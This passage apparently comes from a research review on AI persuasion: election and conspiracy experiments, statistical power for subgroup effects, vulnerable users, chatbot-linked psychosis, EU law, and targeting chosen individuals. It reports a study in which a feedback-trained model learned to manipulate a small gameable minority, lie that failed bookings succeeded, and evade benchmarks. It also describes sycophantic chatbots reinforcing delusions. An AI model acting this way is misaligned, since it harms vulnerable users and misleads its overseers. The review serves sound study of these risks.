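Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran similar experiments before elections in the US, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference from 0 (fully for one candidate) to 100 (fully for the other), then talked with a model arguing for one of the two. They knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The groups that heard opposing sides ended up 2.9 points apart in the US (2.0–3.7), 10.0 in Canada (7.5–12.6) and 9.9 in Poland (6.7–13.2).

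These figures are gaps between people whom the models tried to persuade in opposite directions. If the two models were equally effective, each moved people by about half the gap, or 1.5 points in the US and 5 in Canada and Poland. The gaps aren't directly comparable to the 13.9 points from the UK, which were measured against a neutral chat.

The effect was about three times as large in Canada and Poland as in the US, but this doesn't establish that Canadians and Poles are three times as persuadable as Americans. The candidates and parts of the design also differed, and opinions of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris may have been unusually firm. When Lin and colleagues told the models not to use facts or evidence, the effect shrank from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Changing the instructions therefore made about as much difference as moving from the US to Canada.

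The effects in Canada and Poland also varied by policy issue. But participants had chosen the issue that mattered most to them, so people who discussed housing, for example, may have differed in many other ways from people who discussed immigration. Researchers would have to assign issues at random to separate the effect of the issue from differences between the people who chose it.

In a smaller experiment before Massachusetts voted on legalising some psychedelic drugs, about 500 people rated their support for the measure from 0 to 100. Among 99 strong opponents, talking with a model that argued for the measure raised support by 14.8 points compared with a control group (6.0–23.7). Among 209 strong supporters, talking with a model that argued against it lowered support by 5.6 points (2.3–8.9). Even people with firm views evidently shifted, and the opponents seem to have moved further than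 the supporters.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 9.3-point difference between the two effects has a 95% interval from about 0 to 19. The groups also heard opposite arguments, so opponents of psychedelics may be more open to persuasion, or the case for legalisation may have been better.

The limits of a response scale can create a difference between groups. Lin and colleagues asked Americans how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100. Among Harris supporters who began below 100, those who talked with the pro-Harris model ended 5.2 points higher than those who talked with the pro-Trump one. Among those who began at 100, the gap was 0.5 points. Nobody at 100 can give a higher answer, so this difference does not show that committed voters are harder to influence.

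### Equal averages, unequal tails

Two average effects can match even when the number of people who change their minds by a large amount differs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100 could continue. A model then argued for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments it was allowed to make up evidence.

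In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points on average when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that chance could easily explain. But these averages don't show how often individuals changed their minds by a large amount. 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards disbelief when the model argued against the theory, while only 7% moved at least 40 points towards belief when it argued for it. Promoting a theory more often produced small changes. The fourth experiment, with newer models, also found more large changes from debunking than from promoting.

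The 0–100 scale may account for some of the gap. Only people who started at 40 or above could fall by 40 points, and only people who started at 60 or below could rise by 40. The average starting point was 55, so a fall of that size was probably possible for more people than a rise.

These percentages also measure changes in people's ratings, not the effect of the conversation on each person. Costello and colleagues left out a control group because earlier experiments had found almost no average change among people who chatted about something unrelated, but an average of zero can still include some large movements in both directions. A single rating can also be unstable. In the second experiment, one participant began uncertain, at 49, about the claim that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. The rating rose to 99 after the model supplied invented evidence, then fell to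 10 in the same sitting after a second conversation, in which another model corrected the false claims.

### Which traits predict a larger response

Several teams have looked for people who are easier to persuade using a method called a causal forest, which is built from decision trees. To make a tree, a program tries splitting the participants by different traits, for instance at age 50 or at a certain level of trust in AI, and estimates the treatment's average effect in each group. It keeps the split where the two effects differ most, then repeats the search within each group. A single tree picks up many chance patterns, so the program makes many trees from random portions of the data and combines them to estimate the average effect for people with any given combination of traits.

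That estimate is still the effect for a subgroup, though a very narrow one. Two people who gave the same answers to every background question get the same estimate, even if the conversation affected them differently.

Lin and colleagues applied the method to their Canadian and Polish data. In Canada, the most important trait was trust in AI, and people who trusted AI more moved further. In Poland, it was age, and older people moved less. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance and label them exploratory. The Canadian forest used data from only 766 people, and the researchers set some of them aside to check the results. If younger people also tend to trust AI more, a forest could easily rank age first in one sample and trust first in another, so the results need not mean that Canadians and Poles differ.

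Costello and colleagues had a larger sample. Their forest estimated each person's "swing", the expected rise in belief when the model promotes the theory plus the expected fall when it argues against it. The swing averaged 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter. Trust in AI was again among the strongest predictors, adding 5.4 points per standard deviation. The swing was 4.2 points smaller for frequent users of AI and slightly smaller for more educated people. Age, race, religiosity and politics made no reliable difference.

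The range from 17.5 to 39.1 is the closest this research comes to measuring how much people differ, but some of it probably reflects differences between models and theories. The forest also took into account which model each participant had talked with and which theory they had discussed. Adding the effects in the two directions gives a swing of about 16 points for a version of GPT-4o restricted to accurate claims, and about 40 for Claude Opus 4.6. The forest excluded conversations in which the model did not argue its assigned side, which narrows that gap but does not close it. Many people in the least movable quarter may simply have talked with a less persuasive model. The swing also varied by theory, from 18.3 points for a cover-up at Area 51 to 38.7 for the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job.

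*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports on Talk2AI, a project in which 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with one of four models about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, they rated how much it had changed their views. Trust in language models was the best predictor of reported change. People who were agreeable, extraverted or enjoyed demanding mental tasks also reported more change.

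Because participants had repeated conversations, the data can show whether the same people keep reporting large changes. Traits and features of the conversations explained 17% of the variation in reported opinion change, and allowing each participant a personal baseline raised this to 55%. Participants therefore had large, lasting differences in how much change they reported, which the questionnaires mostly failed to capture. Some people may be much easier to influence, or they may just choose higher numbers on a slider. The data can't separate these explanations, because Talk2AI had no control group and relied on people's own reports. Carrillo and colleagues advise reading the answers as a sense of having been influenced, and they found that people's conviction in their original position stayed fairly steady. The evidence does not support the "only" in the paper's title, because a trait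 that predicts more change does not show that people without it cannot be persuaded.

Trust in AI is the only predictor that recurs in all three projects, which used different countries, topics and measures, so it is the best supported so far. An attacker could often guess how much a person trusts AI from how they talk about it.

### Why most studies are weak on differences

Researchers usually recruit enough people to detect an average effect. Detecting an interaction, which is a difference between the effects in two groups, such as women and men, takes far more people. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) explains the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*.

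When an experiment treats half of its N participants and their ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average effect (the typical size of its chance error) is 2σ/√N. If researchers split the participants into two equal groups, estimate the effect in each, and subtract one estimate from the other, the standard error of the difference is 4σ/√N. This is twice as large because each estimate uses half as many people and the difference combines the errors of both.

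The difference between groups is also likely to be smaller than the average effect. In Gelman's example, the effect is 15 in one group and 25 in the other, so the average is 20 and the difference is 10. The difference is half the size of the average effect and its standard error is twice as large. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting the difference as reliably as the average effect takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

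How much larger the sample must be depends on how much the groups differ. It must be four times as large for effects of 10 and 30, but the original sample is enough for effects of 0 and 40. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, similarly concludes that if an experiment with 100 people can detect an effect, an equally reliable test of whether some condition reduces that effect by 70% needs 800 people.

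Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. A study with 80% power to detect the average effect has only about 10% power to detect a difference in effects half that size. With so little power, an estimate reaches statistical significance only when chance has inflated it, so the differences the study does detect will appear, on average, more than three times their true size. This is a good reason for caution about the traits that ranked highest in the exploratory analyses.

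Gelman assumes two groups of equal size. People who might be at particular risk, such as users in a mental health crisis, are usually a small minority, and then the problem is worse. If a group makes up a share s of the participants, the standard error of the difference between its effect and everyone else's is 2σ/√(N × s × (1 − s)). Suppose 1,000 people take part and σ is 25 points. These are the smallest effects that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting:

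| What the study is trying to detect | Smallest detectable size |
|---|---|
| An average effect | 4.4 points |
| A difference between two equal halves | 8.9 points |
| A difference between 5% of people and the rest | 20 points |

Adjusting for ratings taken before the conversation would reduce all three figures by about the same proportion, so the last would still be more than four times the first. A model could move a vulnerable 5% of users 10 points more than everyone else, and a study of this size would probably find no significant difference.

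Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that two groups differ because an effect was significant in one and not in the other. Data Colada describes how often this happens. The AI's lead over human persuaders was not significant in four of the 49 groups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, but some of those four may have been small. Only a direct test of the difference between groups could show that the lead was smaller in those four than in the others.

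Larger samples alone would not settle the matter, because a subgroup analysis can find only variation that follows a measured trait. If a model moved half of all Democrats by 10 points and the other half not at all, and did the same to Republicans, both parties would have an average effect of 5 points. A study of a million people would correctly find that party makes no difference, but it would miss the variation within each party. The two halves might differ in something that no questionnaire asked about, such as a recent bereavement, or in whether the model happened to use the one argument that the person found convincing.

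## Susceptible subgroups and vulnerable users

People who discuss AI influence often describe certain groups as vulnerable, such as teenagers, lonely users or people in a mental health crisis. "Vulnerable" can mean that they respond more to the same message, that the same degree of response harms them more, or that they see such messages more often. A standard persuasion experiment measures only how much they respond.

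### Susceptibility, vulnerability and exposure

Susceptibility is how much a given message changes a person's beliefs or behaviour. Vulnerability is how much harm a given change would do to them. Exposure is how often they encounter messages that could cause that change.

Suppose two people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting on bad financial advice each time a chatbot offers it. One gets such advice twice a year and would lose £500 by acting on it. The other gets it 200 times a year and would lose £20,000. Their expected losses are £1 and £4,000 a year, even though they are equally susceptible. An experiment that gave each of them one conversation and then asked whether they agreed with the advice would show no difference between them.

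Researchers often blur susceptibility and vulnerability. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, define "behavioral vulnerability" as users' susceptibility to manipulative responses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the concern that people with mental health problems may both use AI more heavily and be more susceptible to having their symptoms amplified. Heavier use and greater susceptibility need separate evidence.

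A lonely person who talks to a chatbot for hours a day has high exposure to it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Heavy users of AI were 11 times more likely to have done so. But heavy use doesn't make someone easy to persuade in any one conversation. Loneliness may also increase vulnerability, since a lonely user has fewer friends who might talk them out of a bad idea.

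A person in a manic episode may act on a new belief within hours, by spending their savings or leaving their job, so even slight influence can do a lot of damage. Their susceptibility probably depends on whether a message agrees with what they already believe. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Someone in his condition may be very receptive to agreement and almost impossible to argue with.

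Teenagers also have high exposure to chatbots. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, cites a survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17, a quarter of whom used chatbots for mental health support. Aquilina also describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions and hallucinations who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot had assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had slept badly or not at all for a week, so the chatbot was not the only possible cause. High exposure doesn't show whether the same message changes teenagers' views more than adults', and experiments on adults can't show this either.

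An older person might be less susceptible to fraud than average and still have the most to lose from it. Older participants were persuaded less in the Polish election experiment, although results about political opinions are a poor guide to how people respond to scams. A retired person who loses their savings may have no way to earn them back. Older people's exposure to fraud depends mainly on how often criminals contact them.

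### A model that learned whom to target

So far the message has been the same for everyone. A chatbot can also learn to behave well with most users and badly with a few, without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, in an experiment where other language models played all the users.

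The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The model replied to the opening of a conversation, and a simulated user rated the reply. The researchers then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to train the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. They repeated these steps with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

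At first, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could win a good rating from them. The model learned such tactics within a few rounds. In therapy-style chats, it encouraged users who said they wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent. In another setting, a software error prevented the model from booking a trip, and users gave poor ratings if it reported the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

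Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users were gameable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a background for each user, which the model being trained could read. The gameable users' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others' implied that they made their own decisions. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the gameable users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the backgrounds did not describe the gameable users as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

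This is because a model that encouraged everybody would get poor ratings from 98% of users, while one that encouraged nobody would miss out on good ratings from the other 2%. To get good ratings from both groups, a model would have to work out which kind of user it was talking to.

Williams and colleagues then ran public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original. Averaging partly explains this, because even if the model had misbehaved with every gameable user, 98% of its conversations would have looked normal. The benchmark questions also lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour, so adding more of the same questions would not have helped. Language models that read the training conversations could spot the blatant encouragement in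 the therapy chats, but they could miss subtler manipulation, and only the developer has access to those conversations.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

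The experiment shows that ordinary training on user ratings can produce a model that behaves far worse towards a small group than it does on average. An evaluator who tests a model only on typical users can't rule this out. The experiment doesn't show that 2% of real people are gameable, or that any model on the market targets them. It also doesn't measure persuasion in the therapy chats, because those users already wanted to do something harmful.

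### Severe cases in real use

Four counts from real use have a known denominator. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many weekly users showed signs of a crisis. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

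The other two counts come from medical records. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of a US medical centre from December 2022 to April 2026. Danish researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness (Fortune, 2026) and found 38 for whom chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences (Aarhus University, *New research*).

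| Sign or outcome | Denominator | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | Weekly ChatGPT users | 0.07% | OpenAI |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Weekly ChatGPT users | 0.15% | OpenAI |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Weekly ChatGPT users | 0.15% | OpenAI |
| User in acute crisis or similar distress | Claude.ai conversations | About 0.3% | Sharma and colleagues |
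| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | Claude.ai conversations | 0.076% | Sharma and colleagues |
| Signs that a distortion of belief had occurred | Claude.ai conversations | 0.048% | Sharma and colleagues |
| Psychosis that chatbot use appeared to worsen | 215,712 patients in mental health care | 0.013% (28 people) | Bergson and colleagues |
| Apparent harm from chatbot use | Nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness | 0.07% (38 people) | Aarhus University |

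Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the 2025 rate of 0.07% still held, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. The categories overlap, so adding the three ChatGPT rates together would count some people twice.

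The true number could be quite different, because rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose 0.05% of users have these symptoms, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users, and three in seven of those flagged would not have the symptoms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases, and calls these estimates initial.

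The ChatGPT figures for psychosis and suicide count people in distress, whatever the cause, so they don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. They are evidence that many people at risk of serious harm talk to the system every week.

Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring influence. They rated a conversation as having severe potential to distort beliefs when, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion or made up information. In some conversations, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" about supposed plots against the user. The researchers treated acting on a false belief as one sign that a user's beliefs had actually changed. They regard their figure for these cases of actual change as a minimum, since people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it. Their rates are per conversation, so one person with ten alarming conversations could count ten times.

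Conversations with more distressed users more often had the potential to distort beliefs, values or actions, and more often showed signs of having done so. Distressed people may be more susceptible, but the same Claude model rated both distress and distortion from the same transcript, so an emotional conversation may have raised both ratings. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Feedback like this from real users could teach a model the behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced with simulated users.

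Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% is the share of mental health patients whose notes, over more than three years, linked a chatbot to worsening psychosis. The 0.07% from ChatGPT is the share of all users with possible symptoms in a given week, whether or not the chatbot had anything to do with them. Because the two figures measure different things, they can't really support each other, though Bergson and colleagues suggest that they agree. The hospital figure probably misses many cases, because a patient has to mention the chatbot and a clinician has to write it down.

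Other collections of reports show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody knows how many people had similar conversations and didn't report them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), for example, draws on 185 reports from users and people who know them, 102 of which involved delusions.

### Why paid panels miss these users

Most persuasion studies recruit adults from paid panels, which excludes 13-year-olds. A person in a manic episode might belong to a panel but is unlikely to complete a questionnaire during the episode. Researchers also have an ethical duty not to subject people in crisis to experiments that might worsen their condition.

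Even studies of regular chatbot users can exclude those most at risk. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. But participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who feel they can't cope without a chatbot would probably refuse. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 participants. Their average age was about 40, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot.

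Even a representative sample would include few people with rare conditions. If 0.07% of participants had signs of psychosis or mania, the 610-person Gemini 3 Pro experiment would include 0.4 such people on average. The study with 76,977 participants would include about 54, spread across 19 models and 707 issues, which is too few to change the average effect noticeably.

Participants in experiments also usually get far less exposure. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 19 people who exchanged about 391,000 messages with chatbots, an average of more than 20,000 each. A typical persuasion study gives each person one conversation of a few minutes, so it can't detect influence that builds up over months, even if its participants include someone susceptible to it.

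### Do chatbots cause the harm?

People who are already ill or lonely may be more likely to seek out chatbots. Someone developing psychosis might spend all night talking to ChatGPT because they can't sleep, and might have become just as ill without it. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will have a first psychotic episode in any given week whatever the chatbot does. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that reports of "AI-associated psychosis" can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen it.

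The hospital records partly fit this explanation. Bergson and colleagues judged that a chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of their 28 patients and set off new ones in only three. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, which may mean that people are especially susceptible early in the illness, or that clinicians ask more questions when they first meet a patient.

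The timing of the cases is suggestive but inconclusive. About 86% of the harmful interactions appeared in the notes after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, though that time made up only about 57% of the study period. But chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of the problem also grew over those years.

Chat logs show the order of events. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports that users and chatbots reinforced each other's false beliefs, and that the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier replies was the strongest influence sustaining delusional content. This makes it less likely that the chatbot was only a passive listener, but it doesn't show what would have happened to the same users without one.

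Delusional spiraling may not require prior illness. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who updates their beliefs by the rules of probability while talking to a chatbot that tends to agree. The user suggests an idea, the chatbot supports it, and the user treats that support as evidence and returns more confident. This ideally rational user could become sure of something false, even when the chatbot never stated a falsehood or when the user knew it might be sycophantic. The simulation shows that this can happen without prior illness, but doesn't measure how common it is.

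Random assignment is the best way to separate the two explanations, but only for the factors that are randomised. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who chatted for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. However, the researchers randomised only the type of chatbot and the topic. Participants chose how long to talk, so those who were already lonelier may have talked more.

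Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned people to have AI assistants blocked for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and the gap was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks later. Selection can't explain the first result, so AI use probably causes a little loneliness in people like these participants, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. However, participants knew how long they had gone without AI, and this may have affected their answers.

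Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, and randomly assigned participants to a version that they talked to every weekday for four weeks. Those with the relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended, so the chatbot's behaviour caused some of their attachment. Overall, four weeks of AI use had no discernible benefit for mental or social health.

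*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. There was no overall effect on loneliness. But people who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it that way reported a greater effect on their relationships with other people. The chatbot may therefore have affected users differently, even though the average effect on loneliness was zero.

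These trials show that chatbots can affect loneliness and attachment in fairly ordinary adults. They don't show whether chatbots cause psychosis or suicide, and no ethical researcher would assign a patient to a chatbot that encourages delusions. A developer could instead give a safer model to a random half of its users first, and compare how often signs of a crisis appear in each half over the following weeks. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced inadequate replies about severe mental health symptoms by 65%, but this measures the model's behaviour, not what happened to users.

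Even if selection explained most of the cases, the risk would not be small, because the people a bad reply could harm most would also be the ones who talk to chatbots the most.

### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of that person, or of someone in the same group, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

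Distorting one person's behaviour can be enough, so a small average effect across all users is not a defence. The words "or effect" could also cover a model that learned from certain users' ratings how to exploit them, even if nobody at the company intended this.

The ban would protect some of the people discussed here better than others. Age covers the teenager and the older person. Someone whose manic episode is part of bipolar disorder would probably qualify through disability, which EU law defines as a long-term impairment, but a person with a single drug-induced episode might not. Loneliness isn't on the list, so a lonely user would have to show that their loneliness amounted to a specific social situation. Otherwise, a separate part of Article 5 might apply, which bans certain manipulative and deceptive techniques whoever the target is. Under either part, a regulator would have to show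 that the system distorted the person's behaviour, and a company could respond that the person was already ill when they started using it.

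## Influence aimed at a chosen person

Targeted influence is the ability to bring a person chosen in advance to a particular belief or act. A chatbot can harm vulnerable users without anyone choosing them, but an attacker who wants a hospital's patient records needs someone with access to them, and that may be only one person. The fewer people an attacker can choose from, the less it helps that some people are easy to influence.

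### Anyone, anyone in a role, or one named person

Influence is easiest when the target can be anyone. A fraudster selling worthless shares, for example, can sell to any buyer. It is harder when the target must be someone in a certain role, such as one of a hospital's six database staff or one of a legislature's 200 members, and hardest when the target must be one named person, such as the hospital's database administrator.

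Suppose 1% of people would do what a model asked and the rest never would. If an attacker contacts N people who resemble a random sample, the chance that at least one of them would comply is 1 − 0.99^N.

| Whom the attacker can use | People to try | Chance that at least one is in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 10,000 | Almost 100% |
| Any member of a legislature | 200 | 87% |
| Any of the database staff | 6 | 5.9% |
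| The administrator | 1 | 1% |

A small tail of people who would comply is enough for the fraudster. It also helps someone targeting a role if enough people hold that role. It helps someone targeting the administrator only if she is in that tail, and contacting other people doesn't change whether she is. Since she either would comply or wouldn't, the 1% in the last row reflects an outsider's uncertainty about which is true.

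People who hold a particular role may also differ from a random sample. If training or selection had reduced the share of legislators in the tail to 0.2%, the chance of finding at least one such person among 200 legislators would fall from 87% to 33%.

### Repeated attempts on one person

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model talked 1% of participants into giving up a password. This could mean that everyone gives in 1% of the time, or that one person in 100 always gives in and the rest never do. An attacker who contacts ten different people has the same chance of at least one success in both cases, 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. But if the attacker tries the same person ten times, the repeated attempts raise the chance of success only in the first case.

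| Who gives in | One attempt | Ten attempts on one person | 100 attempts on one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One person in ten, 10% of the time | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One person in 100, every time | 1% | 1% | 1% |

These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If they are, the figure for ten attempts lies between 1% and 9.6% for any mix of people with a 1% average. It is highest when everyone is equally likely to give in, because no attempts go to people who never would.

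An experiment with one conversation per participant can't separate the three rows, but repeating it on the same people could. Among those who gave in the first time, the share who gave in again would be about 1% in the first row, 10% in the second and 100% in the third. The Talk2AI project found lasting differences between participants, which is some reason to doubt the first row, although the differences were in reported opinion change, not in acts.

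Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. A target who has refused once may become suspicious or warn colleagues, which would make repetition less useful than it is in the table. But the attacker can also learn the target's objection from a refusal and answer it in the next message, under a different name.

### One message for everyone, or one for each person

Suppose people fall into four equally common types, who respond to authority, sympathy, urgency or reward. Each person gives up a password 40% of the time when the message suits their type, and never otherwise. Any single message sent to everyone then succeeds 10% of the time on average, because it suits only a quarter of them. If everyone receives the message that suits them, the average is 40%. An evaluator who tested the four messages separately on the whole population would report 10% for each.

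Let pᵢ(m) be the chance that person i gives in to message m. Then:

average over people of [highest pᵢ(m) over messages] ≥ highest over messages of [average pᵢ(m) over people]

The left side averages the chance that each person is persuaded by the message that works best on them, which gives 40% here. The right side is the highest average chance that any single message achieves, which is 10% here. The inequality always holds because no message can work better on a person than that person's best message. The two sides are equal only if one message is best, or ties for best, with everyone. An attacker targeting the administrator cares only about the highest chance that any message has of persuading her, not about either average.

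Tailoring helps only when different people respond best to different messages. Large differences in how persuadable people are aren't enough. Suppose half of the population gives in 60% of the time to message A and 50% to message B, while the other half gives in 6% of the time to A and 5% to B. The first half is ten times as persuadable, but A is the best choice for everyone, so tailoring gains nothing.

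The attacker also has to work out which message suits which person. Guessing at random among the four types brings the average back to 10%. A good general message can work better than a tailored one if the attacker often guesses wrong. If a fifth message persuaded 30% of people of every type, tailoring would persuade more people only if the attacker guessed the type correctly more than three-quarters of the time.

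When the administrator is the only target, an attacker who knows nothing about her can still reach the same 40% by sending all four messages in turn, provided that the failed ones don't put her on guard. In a conversation, a model could try all four approaches within a few minutes.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted political advertisements, as MIT News describes in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first tested many video advertisements about a US citizenship bill and a universal basic income on over 23,000 people. A machine learning model used the results to predict which advertisement would work best on each viewer. In a second phase with over 5,000 people, they compared the model's choices with the single best advertisement for everyone.

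Choosing each viewer's advertisement by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Using more characteristics added no further benefit. The benefit varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a further experiment on a less common kind of campaign. Targeting can therefore have a substantial advantage, at least when the alternative is a fixed set of videos.

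### Demographic data

A language model can write a new message for each person instead of choosing one from an existing set. Few comparisons between AI and human persuaders have tested this. Only one study in Hölbling and colleagues' review explicitly used personalisation, so their pooled result provides almost no evidence about the effect of personalisation.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 up to nine demographic and political facts about a participant and had it write a persuasive message for that person. Other participants read a message tailored to the wrong facts, or one that GPT-4 wrote without any personal facts. The table gives each message's effect in percentage points, compared with a control group.

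| Issue | Tailored to the right facts | Tailored to the wrong facts | Not tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

How effective tailoring appears depends heavily on what it is compared with. On NATO, a message tailored to correct facts about the recipient was almost six times as effective as one tailored to incorrect facts, but only two-thirds as effective as the untailored message. Averaged over the four issues, the correctly tailored messages did not differ significantly in effect from either alternative. Each additional fact used for tailoring changed the effect by 0.13 points, which chance could easily explain.

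Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most convincing case for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what different groups believe, or reduced each group to its most common opinion and so written in stereotypes. A better model could avoid those two mistakes, but personalising would still add little if the most convincing case is much the same for every reader. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, a later response to two critics, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that a result from one model and one style of prompt doesn't show that AI can't personalise effectively.

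*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) also reports that donation appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial US issues.

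The best-known result in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated GPT-4 or another person in writing for ten minutes. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

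The odds of ending in closer agreement with the opponent were 81% higher (26% to 161%) against GPT-4 with the data than against a human without it. That figure combines the effects of replacing the human with GPT-4 and supplying the data. Against GPT-4 without the data, the odds were 22% higher than against the human, so the data alone multiplied the odds by about 1.5 (1.81 ÷ 1.22). The P value for the difference between GPT-4 with and without the data was 0.04, so a difference at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the data had no effect. The evidence for tailoring is therefore much weaker than the 81% figure suggests. Human debaters gained no detectable advantage from the same data.

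The debates also differed from most chats because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage and assigned participants a side to argue. People tended to become more convinced of the side they had argued in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had data about them. Knowing something about the reader may matter more when a model has room for only one argument than when it can write 300 words of facts.

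### Personality profiles

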